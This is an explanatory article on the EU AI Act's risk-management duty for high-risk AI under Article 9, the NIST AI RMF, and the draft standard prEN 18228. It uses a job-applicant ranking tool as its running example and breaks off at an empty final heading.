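# Risk management for high-risk AI: Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and methods from aerospace

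## What a risk management system is, and who must have one

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply on different dates. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk, and sets far fewer requirements for the rest.

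One of those duties, set out in Article 9, is to have a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. "System" here means a way of working, with procedures, records and people responsible for them, rather than a piece of software. For example, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants has to identify how the program could harm people, reduce those risks, test whether the reduction worked, and revisit the analysis as it learns from employers' experience with the program. It must document this work and continue it throughout the program's life.

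### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

An electric kettle illustrates the vocabulary. The boiling water is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and the harm is a scald. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Suppose the manufacturer estimates that one kettle in 10,000 badly scalds somebody each year. The manufacturer adds a locking lid, shortens the cord so that a toddler cannot pull it, and prints a warning in the manual. Each of these is a risk control measure, which the Act calls a "risk management measure". If the rate then falls to one in 200,000, a million kettles cause five bad scalds a year instead of a hundred.

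Those five are the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. It will not reach zero, because water hot enough to boil can scald. If the manufacturer sets rules for that decision in advance, they are its risk acceptability criteria. A kettle can also cause shocks and fires, and the risk from each hazard may be tolerable while the combined risk is too high for the product to be sold. Article 9 therefore requires a judgement on each hazard and another on the whole system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page uses both "hazard" and "residual risk", but the Act defines neither.

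For AI, harm covers damage to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the ranking program, the hazard might be training data from years when the employer hired mostly men, and the harm might be that a qualified woman doesn't get an interview. Such harm is harder to count than scalds, which send people to hospital, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that the software marked her down.

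### Two traditions of risk management

Product engineers have worked with these terms for decades. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk in almost the same words as Article 3(2) of the Act (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In this product-safety tradition, risk is about who or what gets hurt, regardless of whether the manufacturer loses money.

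The risk department of a bank or a ministry usually works in a different tradition. Its standard reference is ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, such as profit, delivery dates or reputation, and the effect can be positive.

The same measure can count as risk treatment in one tradition but not in the other. Suppose the vendor of the ranking program buys insurance against discrimination claims. Under ISO 31000, this would be a legitimate treatment of the risk, because the vendor's own exposure falls. Under Article 9 it achieves nothing, because the rejected applicants are no better off. Article 9 belongs to the product-safety tradition, but it also covers fundamental rights, for which engineers have no established scale of severity.

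The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in January 2023 as NIST AI 100-1. The framework draws on ISO 31000 and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, but it covers harm to people and society as well as to the organisation.

Aerospace practice draws on both traditions. NASA tracks threats to a project's safety, performance, cost and schedule in a repeating cycle. Makers of large passenger aircraft must show a regulator that the worse a failure's effect would be, the less probable the failure is.

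### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial summary, gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is based on how a system is used, so it includes a modest model that ranks job applicants but not a far more capable one that recommends films. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system.

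A provider can argue its way out of Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) recognises four cases:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
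- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a single format would probably count as performing a narrow procedural task. None of the four exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, and a tool that ranks applicants nearly always does. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but according to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form.

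It is still hard to tell whether borderline systems are high-risk. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with worked examples. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* dates the draft to 19 May, and the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation.

The other route covers products, such as medical devices and toys, that are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

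The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, tightened the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a feature that halts a hospital infusion pump when it detects air in the line would presumably qualify, while one that helps nurses find a menu would not.

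Whether Article 9 applies to a product depends on which of Annex I's two sections covers it. Products under Section A, such as medical devices, must meet all the high-risk requirements. Section B covers civil aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, among other products. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to these products, and Article 9 is not one of them. Instead, the EU is to write corresponding requirements into the rules for each sector. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the sector laws for Section A products already protect people equally well. In those cases, providers can skip the overlapping requirements of the AI Act, including those in Article 9.

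### Providers and deployers

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a software firm sells the ranking program to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain builds the program for its own hiring, it is both. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they sell there or if someone uses their system's output there.

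Article 9 binds providers. Its opening sentence does not say who must establish the risk management system, but Article 16 makes providers responsible for all the requirements in that part of the Act. Deployers have a lighter list of duties in Article 26, which includes following the provider's instructions and assigning people to oversee the system. A weakness of this arrangement is that the supermarket chain sees who applies and who gets rejected, while the provider, which has to manage the risk, learns this only if the chain passes the information on.

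A deployer can become a provider under Article 25, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A chain that used a general office assistant to screen job applicants would therefore have to comply with Article 9. The original provider must then share its documentation and the limitations and failure modes it knows of, and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system.

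Separate duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, the large models that power chatbots and that other companies build products on.

### Showing conformity, and the fines

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a demonstration that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess themselves in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation. So no outside body has to examine a recruitment tool's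 risk management before employers start using it.

Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where those stand in for standards. If they have, they may choose self-assessment instead. For products under Section A of Annex I, the AI requirements become part of whatever assessment the product law already requires.

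A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider can avoid repeated assessments by specifying the permitted changes in advance and documenting them.

A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it has to justify its compliance from the text of the law alone, and the law gives very little guidance on questions such as whether a residual risk is acceptable. The standard meant to support Article 9, prEN 18228, was still a draft in 2026.

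Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*). For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. Giving an authority or a notified body misleading information can bring a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Because providers of Annex III systems normally assess their own compliance, much of the pressure to take Article 9 seriously has to come from these fines and from inspections after release.

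### The postponed dates

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and a year later to systems in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

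The legislators' stated reason was that standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that supervise the Act. Cooley reports that companies and governments had complained that, without standards, nobody could be sure how to demonstrate conformity. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that, under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available. The Parliament and the Council both rejected that and insisted on fixed dates. Companies can now plan around a fixed date, but the duties will begin then even if the standard is not ready.

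Some of the resistance was to other measures in the package. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) gathered in March, Finland opposed adding new prohibited practices, arguing that they would push adoption closer to the August deadline. The final law contains two new prohibitions, one on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and one on child abuse material. An agreement was expected in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes a further delay to a dispute over the products in Annex I.

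The delay drew criticism from opposite sides. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, attacked the Commission's wider digital package as a rollback of protections when it appeared in November 2025. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus failed to fix this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only bought time. That description is fair for Article 9, because the Omnibus did not change its text.

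Under Article 111(2), a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private customers. A vendor that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore sell it to private customers indefinitely without an Article 9 process, which gives vendors an incentive to launch early.

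Most vendors soon update their machine-learning products, so how many systems stay exempt depends on which updates count as significant. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system from before the deadline will typically not have had that assessment, so it is unclear what its provider should compare the change with.

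## Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Article 9 has ten paragraphs. Paragraphs 1 and 2 set up the risk management process, paragraphs 3 to 5 define which risks it covers and what the provider must do about them, and paragraphs 6 to 8 cover testing. Paragraph 9 concerns vulnerable people, and paragraph 10 concerns companies that already manage risk under other EU laws.

The Commission proposed a version of Article 9 with nine paragraphs in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022. The Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, and EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, prints them beside the Commission's text. Negotiators for the three institutions then worked out a compromise, which Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024) reproduces in nearly final form.

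*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) interprets Article 9 phrase by phrase, using its wording, context, purpose and history. Schuett worked from the Commission's 2021 draft and did not expect it to change much, because the requirements were vague and uncontroversial. The final Act kept the article's structure but changed several of the phrases Schuett had interpreted.

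### The process (paragraphs 1 and 2)

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. The Act does not define these terms. Schuett considers a system established once the responsible managers have approved its policies and procedures, and implemented once the staff understand and follow them. It is documented if the provider can show it to an authority in writing, and maintained if somebody regularly reviews it. On this reading, a provider that buys a template manual and files it away has documented a system but not implemented it. Paragraph 1 has not changed since 2021, so Schuett's reading still applies.

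Paragraph 2 describes a continuous process that the provider must plan and run over the system's whole life. It has four steps:

- **(a)** Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system serves its intended purpose.
- **(b)** Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
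- **(c)** Evaluate other risks that come to light through post-market monitoring, the provider's review of experience with systems in use.
- **(d)** Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in step (a).

In step (a), the vendor of the applicant-ranking program might find that the program marks down career breaks, which mostly hurts mothers. In step (b), it estimates how often this keeps a qualified applicant from getting an interview. It also considers likely misuse in this step, such as recruiters rejecting everyone below twentieth place without opening their applications. After release, complaints might show that the program also underrates people who write in a second language, and the vendor would evaluate that risk in step (c).

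Schuett follows the product-safety vocabulary of ISO/IEC Guide 51, taking "estimation" to mean working out the probability and severity of harm, and "evaluation" to mean deciding whether the risk is acceptable. "Analysis" normally includes estimation, so steps (a) and (b) overlap, though this causes few problems. Schuett suggested deleting "analysis" or adjusting step (b), but the legislators kept both "analysis" and "estimation".

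How hard a provider has to look for risks matters more. Schuett would call a risk known if the harm has already happened, or is certain to happen, and the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort. An entry in a public incident database would be enough. Schuett would call a risk foreseeable if it has not yet materialised but somebody could identify it, and would expect more effort from the provider the graver the possible harm. The final text changed the 2021 draft's "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable", which fits Schuett's view that the effort required depends on the harm, but also gives providers an argument for ending the search.

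In the Commission's proposal, step (a) covered risks "associated with" each system but didn't specify who bore them. The final version covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which excludes threats to a vendor's own revenue. The Parliament had wanted to add democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but the negotiators left these out. Damage to an election therefore counts only to the extent that it interferes with someone's rights.

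Schuett thinks the provider must go through the steps at least twice, once during development and once before release. If no available measure brings the risk down to an acceptable level, the provider has to stop. Article 9 does not state this, but it follows from the rule on residual risk in paragraph 5. Schuett also wanted a duty to check whether the risk management system itself works, for instance through internal audit. The final text partly does this by requiring "regular systematic review", whereas the 2021 draft required only updating.

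### Which risks count (paragraph 3)

Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The 2021 draft had no such limit; the Council added it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), the Council's version also covered only the risks most likely to arise in intended use and excluded those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Negotiators later restored the coverage of misuse and removed "most likely", but kept the limit.

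In the January 2024 text that Schoenherr reproduces, the limit applied to risks "referred to in this paragraph", meaning those covered by the four steps. The final version has "this Article", which extends the limit to the judgement on residual risk in paragraph 5. Read literally, the final wording excludes risk that no further design work can reasonably remove. Much residual risk is of that kind, so there would be almost nothing left to judge under paragraph 5.

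A more sensible reading applies the limit at the start, when the provider asks whether design or information can reduce or eliminate a hazard. If it can, the risk that remains after the provider's measures is still covered by Article 9. Leaving out a feature is also a design decision. A vendor that can't make its automatic scoring of video interviews work for people who stammer can remove the scoring, so being unable to fix a feature will rarely take a risk out of Article 9.

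### The other requirements (paragraph 4)

Article 9 sits in the same part of the Act as six other sets of requirements, reproduced as they stand after this year's amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They cover:

- the quality of training and test data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- automatic logs (Article 12)
- instructions for deployers (Article 13)
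- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Under paragraph 4, the provider has to consider how these requirements affect one another when it chooses its measures. Removing postcodes from the ranking program's data may reduce ethnic bias but also make its rankings less accurate. An explanation beside each score may help a recruiter spot a mistake, but it may also make the score look more reliable than it is. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to trust a system's output too much, known as automation bias. The aim of paragraph 4 is to reduce risk more effectively with an "appropriate balance" among the measures, so the provider has to justify them together.

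Schuett sees Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements. The Act assumes that some risk will remain even if a provider meets all of them, and Article 9 requires the provider to find and deal with it. This seems right but incomplete, because risk management also affects how providers meet the other requirements. Under Article 8, they must take the risk management system into account when they do so, and Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the risk. A provider therefore can't meet the requirements of Articles 10 to 15 first and do its risk analysis at the end.

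The 2021 draft also told providers to follow the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including as reflected in harmonised standards. Article 8 now applies the state of the art to all these requirements, without the reference to standards. Dropping the reference did little to reduce the importance of standards, as Schuett had predicted, because following them still brings a presumption of conformity.

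### Design, safeguards, information (paragraph 5)

Paragraph 5 requires that, with the measures in place, the relevant residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible, and then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

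Schuett traces this order to the three-step method in Guide 51 and illustrates it with a language model that produces toxic text. The developer first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to change its behavior. If that is not enough, the developer adds a filter that catches toxic output. Finally, it informs users. For the ranking program, the equivalents might be retraining it to ignore career breaks, an alert when a shortlist has a far smaller share of women than the applicant pool, and a warning in the instructions. Warnings come last because they work only if somebody reads and obeys them. If the vendor can correct a bias in the model, it must do so rather than just disclose it in the instructions.

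The provider also has to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have. A staffing agency with its own data analysts can interpret a table of error rates, but the manager of a small shop probably can't.

The words "as far as technically feasible" replaced the draft Act's "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains why the earlier phrase was contentious. The Commission had taken it from the EU's medical device law but left out that law's qualification that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For medical devices, the Commission had also insisted that manufacturers must not take cost into account, and some consultants responded by advising them to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI companies to do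 the same.

They preferred the Parliament's phrase, which is now law, but thought it workable only with the Parliament's other changes. One would have required that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and another would have had providers weigh measures against the system's benefits, but neither was adopted. Providers can still point to "reasonably" in paragraph 3 and the "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4, but paragraph 5, as worded, still seems to require a design change that is technically feasible but ruinously expensive. Authorities are unlikely to enforce it that way.

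Two other changes favour providers. The draft covered "any" residual risk, but the final text covers only "relevant" residual risk, which presumably lets providers disregard trivial risks. The draft also required providers to tell users about the residual risks they had accepted, and the Parliament wanted them to explain their reasoning too. The final paragraph 5 requires neither. Article 13 fills part of the gap by requiring the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, but deployers will not necessarily learn why the provider judged the remaining risk acceptable.

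### Testing (paragraphs 6 to 8)

Paragraph 6 requires testing that helps the provider choose risk management measures and ensures that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements. Schuett connects "consistently" with distributional shift, where performance often drops because conditions differ from those in the training data. For example, a ranking program trained on office jobs may do badly on warehouse jobs.

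Paragraph 8 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, and a threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. Suppose the vendor decides in advance that the program may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified women, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. Experienced recruiters select the CVs of 400 qualified women, and the program rejects 16 of them, or 4%. The program fails, because with such a small sample the true rate could still be about 6%. If it had rejected 80 out of 2,000, also 4%, the upper limit on the true rate would be just under 5% and it would pass.

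The Act does not prescribe any metric, number or level of confidence. It does require vendors to define their metrics before testing, because a vendor that saw the results first could choose a metric on which its product looks good. The 2021 draft referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics, and Schuett thought the legislators had probably chosen "preliminarily" because nobody yet knew which metrics were appropriate. The final text uses "prior defined" instead, so that reading now has little support. A vendor may still revise a bad metric, but it should then test again.

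Providers must test as appropriate during development, and in any event before release. As Schuett pointed out, this duty is narrower than the risk management process, which continues for the system's whole life. The Parliament also wanted test thresholds suited to reasonably foreseeable misuse. The adopted text mentions only the intended purpose, so on its wording a provider does not need to set a threshold for misuse, such as by the recruiter who rejects everyone ranked below twentieth.

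Paragraph 7 lets providers test in real-world conditions, subject to the rules in Article 60. For example, an employer might try the ranking program on real vacancies for a limited period before the vendor puts it on sale. The paragraph replaced a sentence that exempted providers from testing beyond what the system's intended purpose required. Schuett thought that sentence did little more than restate the general principle of proportionality, so providers probably lose nothing by its removal.

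Tests can't establish everything that Article 9 demands. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into activities an assessor can carry out, and separates tests from what it calls controls. Tests measure how the system behaves, for instance under extreme inputs or deliberate attack, or as its data change over time. Controls are procedures and records, such as a check that a person can take over from the system. Test results would not show, for example, whether the vendor has assigned anyone to read complaints.

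### Minors, vulnerable groups and existing procedures (paragraphs 9 and 10)

Providers must consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. This matters for software that marks school exams, and also for the ranking program if supermarkets use it to fill weekend jobs, because many applicants will be 16 or 17. The vendor might find that the program ranks applicants lower for having a short work history.

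The 2021 draft required "specific consideration" of whether children were likely to access the system or be affected by it. The final version drops "specific" and the reference to access, and covers only adverse effects, but it extends to other vulnerable groups, as the Parliament wanted. Article 9 does not define these groups, though people with disabilities are an obvious candidate. The provision refers only to paragraphs 1 to 7, which oddly leaves out the testing thresholds in paragraph 8. A provider would be unwise to rely on this omission, since a threshold set without regard to a large group of the system's intended subjects is hardly appropriate to its purpose.

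Paragraph 10 lets a provider that already runs an internal risk process under another EU law include the Article 9 work in that process or combine the two. The 2021 draft had such a rule only for banks and made combining the two compulsory. The final version covers every sector and makes this optional. Schuett read the draft rule as adding to a bank's existing duties without replacing them, and that reading still holds.

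If a bank builds its own credit-scoring system, its existing risk procedures mainly cover loans that customers fail to repay. For Article 9, it must also examine the harm to creditworthy people whom the system turns down, even though each of them costs the bank very little. A medical device maker has less to add because it already analyses harm to patients, but it may have to cover discrimination and privacy as well. Under Article 8, it can include its AI test reports and documentation in the files that device law already requires.

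### Measures against misuse

Step (d) requires measures against the risks identified in step (a), which covers only intended use. On a literal reading, the vendor would have to estimate the risk from recruiters who misuse the ranking but would not have to take measures against it.

The drafts suggest how this happened. The Parliament had merged step (b) into step (a), so its step (a) covered misuse. Its step (d) referred to "points a and b", even though the same amendments deleted (b); perhaps the old (c) was meant to move up a letter. In the January 2024 text in Schoenherr, step (b) is separate again, but step (d) cites only (a). It looks as if somebody restored step (b) and forgot to add it to the cross-reference. But the Council had wanted to exclude misuse altogether, so a provider could argue that the narrow reference was part of the compromise.

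The best answer comes from paragraph 5, which requires the provider to reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" and does not single out a step. Evaluation takes place in steps (b) and (c), so this wording covers risks from misuse and risks discovered after release. Articles 13 and 14 support this reading, because Article 13 requires instructions to cover foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, and Article 14 makes preventing or minimising such risks an aim of human oversight. Step (c) is also less of a problem than it seems, because a risk that monitoring uncovers in ordinary use is a known risk when the provider next repeats step (a).

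The literal reading would also make it rather pointless for step (b) to cover misuse. An authority or a court would probably reject that reading, but the legislators could have removed the doubt with a few words when they amended the Act in 2026.

### Risks that only the deployer can reduce

Paragraph 3 creates a more serious gap. Suppose a supermarket chain gives each recruiter 200 applications a day. The recruiters accept the program's ranking because they have no time to check it, so its mistakes go uncorrected. The vendor didn't set the workload and can't change it.

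The vendor still has some responsibility, because paragraph 3 includes risks that can be reasonably mitigated by providing technical information. The vendor can state how long a proper review takes, and it can design the screen so that a recruiter has to open an application before rejecting it. Under Article 14, providers are also expected to identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and deployers must follow the instructions. Many risks that seem to be the deployer's responsibility are therefore partly the provider's. The rest depend on the deployer's staffing, incentives and local circumstances.

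For some deployers, the Act addresses this remainder through the fundamental rights impact assessment, set out in *Article 27*. Before first using a high-risk system from Annex III, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will arrange human oversight
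- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and how people can complain.

It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises systems on the market, and updates the assessment if the facts change. It can refer to or copy from its data protection impact assessment, a similar assessment that EU privacy law requires.

This assessment would suit the supermarket's problem well, but the supermarket has no duty to carry it out. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. A town hall that uses the ranking program must therefore carry out the assessment, but a private employer outside these groups need not, whatever its size.

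Even where Article 27 applies, it is weaker than Article 9. It requires the deployer to describe the risks and plan for them, but not to reduce them to an acceptable level. In similar cases, the deployer may also rely on an assessment the provider has already made, although the provider knows least about the deployer's working conditions.

Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* that the duty on public-sector deployers is a minimum, so national authorities may demand stricter scrutiny before deployment. But the duties of providers are fully harmonised. If this is right, a member state worried that overworked officials will approve every software recommendation can impose stricter requirements on those deployers, but can't add requirements to Article 9.

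### Who judges the residual risk

Article 9 requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it. The provider has to make the first judgement, because it is responsible for compliance and, for most Annex III systems, assesses its own conformity. It also has to document the work well enough for an authority to check it.

The harder issue is whether an authority may overrule the provider's judgement or only verify that the provider made one. Schuett argues that a provider's own appetite for risk can't be decisive, because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. This is the better view, since otherwise a provider could comply simply by setting a reckless standard and documenting it.

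Legal review does not answer Fraser and Bello y Villarino's objection that how much discrimination a society should tolerate in exchange for faster hiring is a political question. Commercial providers, they argue, have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They don't much trust standards bodies to decide the question either, because these bodies are dominated by industry insiders and have little experience with human rights. They want affected groups to have a say and regulators to give detailed guidance.

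The Parliament's draft would have partly addressed this by having providers involve experts and outside stakeholders, where relevant, when they reduced risks through design. The final text leaves that out, but providers can still consult rejected applicants, trade unions or equality bodies. A vendor that does so and records its criteria before seeing the test results will find it much easier to defend its judgement to an inspector.

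## The draft European standard and the question of acceptable risk

prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, is the draft standard that would support Article 9. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing it at the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the version that went out for public comment in May 2026. It runs to 71 pages, most of which readers have to buy. The introduction, scope, table of contents and many of the definitions are free. They show how the process fits together and where it comes from, but for most of the individual requirements the headings are the only free evidence.

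### A process from medical devices

According to its introduction, the draft rests on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". In practice, these are mostly the principles of ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. Both standards follow almost the same order, from management responsibilities and staff competence through analysis, evaluation and control to review and work after release. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, and its definition of risk management from a guide for people who write medical device standards. The sentence in its scope that requires acceptability criteria but sets no acceptable level also comes from ISO 14971, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers".

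The process relies on three documents, a risk management policy, a plan and a file. The policy, judging by its heading, governs how a provider sets its criteria for acceptable risk. The plan, if it resembles its model in ISO 14971, applies the policy to one product and specifies who does what, when, and against which criteria. The file contains the records this work produces, including the test plan, and an inspector would ask to see it.

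Risk analysis starts with the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then moves to hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. For a program that marks school essays, the hazard might be that native speakers wrote nearly all its training essays. In the risk scenario, a school with many recent immigrants uses the program for an entrance exam and no teacher rereads the essays. The hazardous situation, which the draft defines as people's exposure to a hazard, arises when a pupil who is still learning the language hands in her essay. The harm is an unfairly low mark that keeps her out of the school. "Risk scenario" seems to correspond to "sequence of events" in ISO 14971.

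ISO 14971 suggests multiplying the probability that a hazardous situation occurs by the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose language learners write 5% of the essays, nobody rereads them, and one in ten of these pupils loses a place because of the program. The probability of harm is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5% per essay. If the program marks 10,000 essays a year, 50 pupils lose a place. A second reading by a teacher would reduce the exposure, and better training data would make the exposure less harmful. The draft's definition of risk allows for both measures, because a note to it counts exposure and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm as part of the probability.

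The provider then compares the estimated risk with its criteria. If the risk is too high, it applies a hierarchy of risk control, which presumably follows Article 9(5) in putting design changes first, then safeguards, then information. The later headings cover verifying the measures, evaluating the residual risk and checking that the controls are complete. A separate clause covers overall residual risk, for which the provider sets separate criteria.

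The next step is a risk management review, which ISO 14971 requires before the product goes on sale. After release, the provider collects information, reviews it and acts on it.

The drafters also departed from ISO 14971. They added a clause on testing, including tests in real-world conditions, because Article 9 has three paragraphs on the subject. They devoted about four pages of the main text to acceptability criteria, with further material in two annexes.

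Unlike ISO 14971, the draft's table of contents has no clause on benefit-risk analysis, although the text under another heading may allow it. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer argue that a device's medical benefits outweigh its residual risk when that risk fails the criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable. There would be a good reason to leave this argument out of the AI standard, because a patient with a pacemaker bears its risks but also gets its benefits, whereas with automatic marking the school saves time and the pupil bears the risk.

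### Why the existing ISO standards fall short

Companies already had international standards they could use. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the general risk management guidance of ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work. According to both the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, and prEN 18228, these standards are not enough for Article 9.

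The main problem with ISO/IEC 23894 is that, like ISO 31000, it focuses on risks to the organisation's own objectives. The company behind the essay-marking program could follow both standards and conclude that unfair marks for immigrants are a minor risk, because few parents complain. ISO 31000 even lets an organisation increase a risk in pursuit of an opportunity, which is hard to defend when other people bear the risk. The draft's scope rules this approach out by stating that the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". *EU Advances Harmonized Standards for AI Act Implementation to Prioritize Public Safety* (2024), by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes the Centre as taking a similar position, that evaluation methods should measure risks to fundamental rights and not just a model's accuracy.

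The form of these standards is also a problem. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 are guidance, so they contain no requirements for an assessor to check. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and companies can be certified against it, but the certificate concerns the organisation. It doesn't show that anyone judged the residual risk of a particular product acceptable.

Buyers may well mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for proof of compliance with the AI Act, because CEN and CENELEC have been consulting on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) warns that nobody intends to harmonise the standard under the Act, so a certificate would bring no presumption of conformity. A separate standard, EN 18286, is the candidate to provide that presumption for quality management.

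The ISO standards are still useful for organising the work. Buscemi and colleagues use all three in their assessment method until the European standards are ready, and Schuett thought that emerging AI risk standards and general frameworks such as ISO 31000 could be a starting point. The draft's annex on ISO 31000 is only about a page long.

### A late draft

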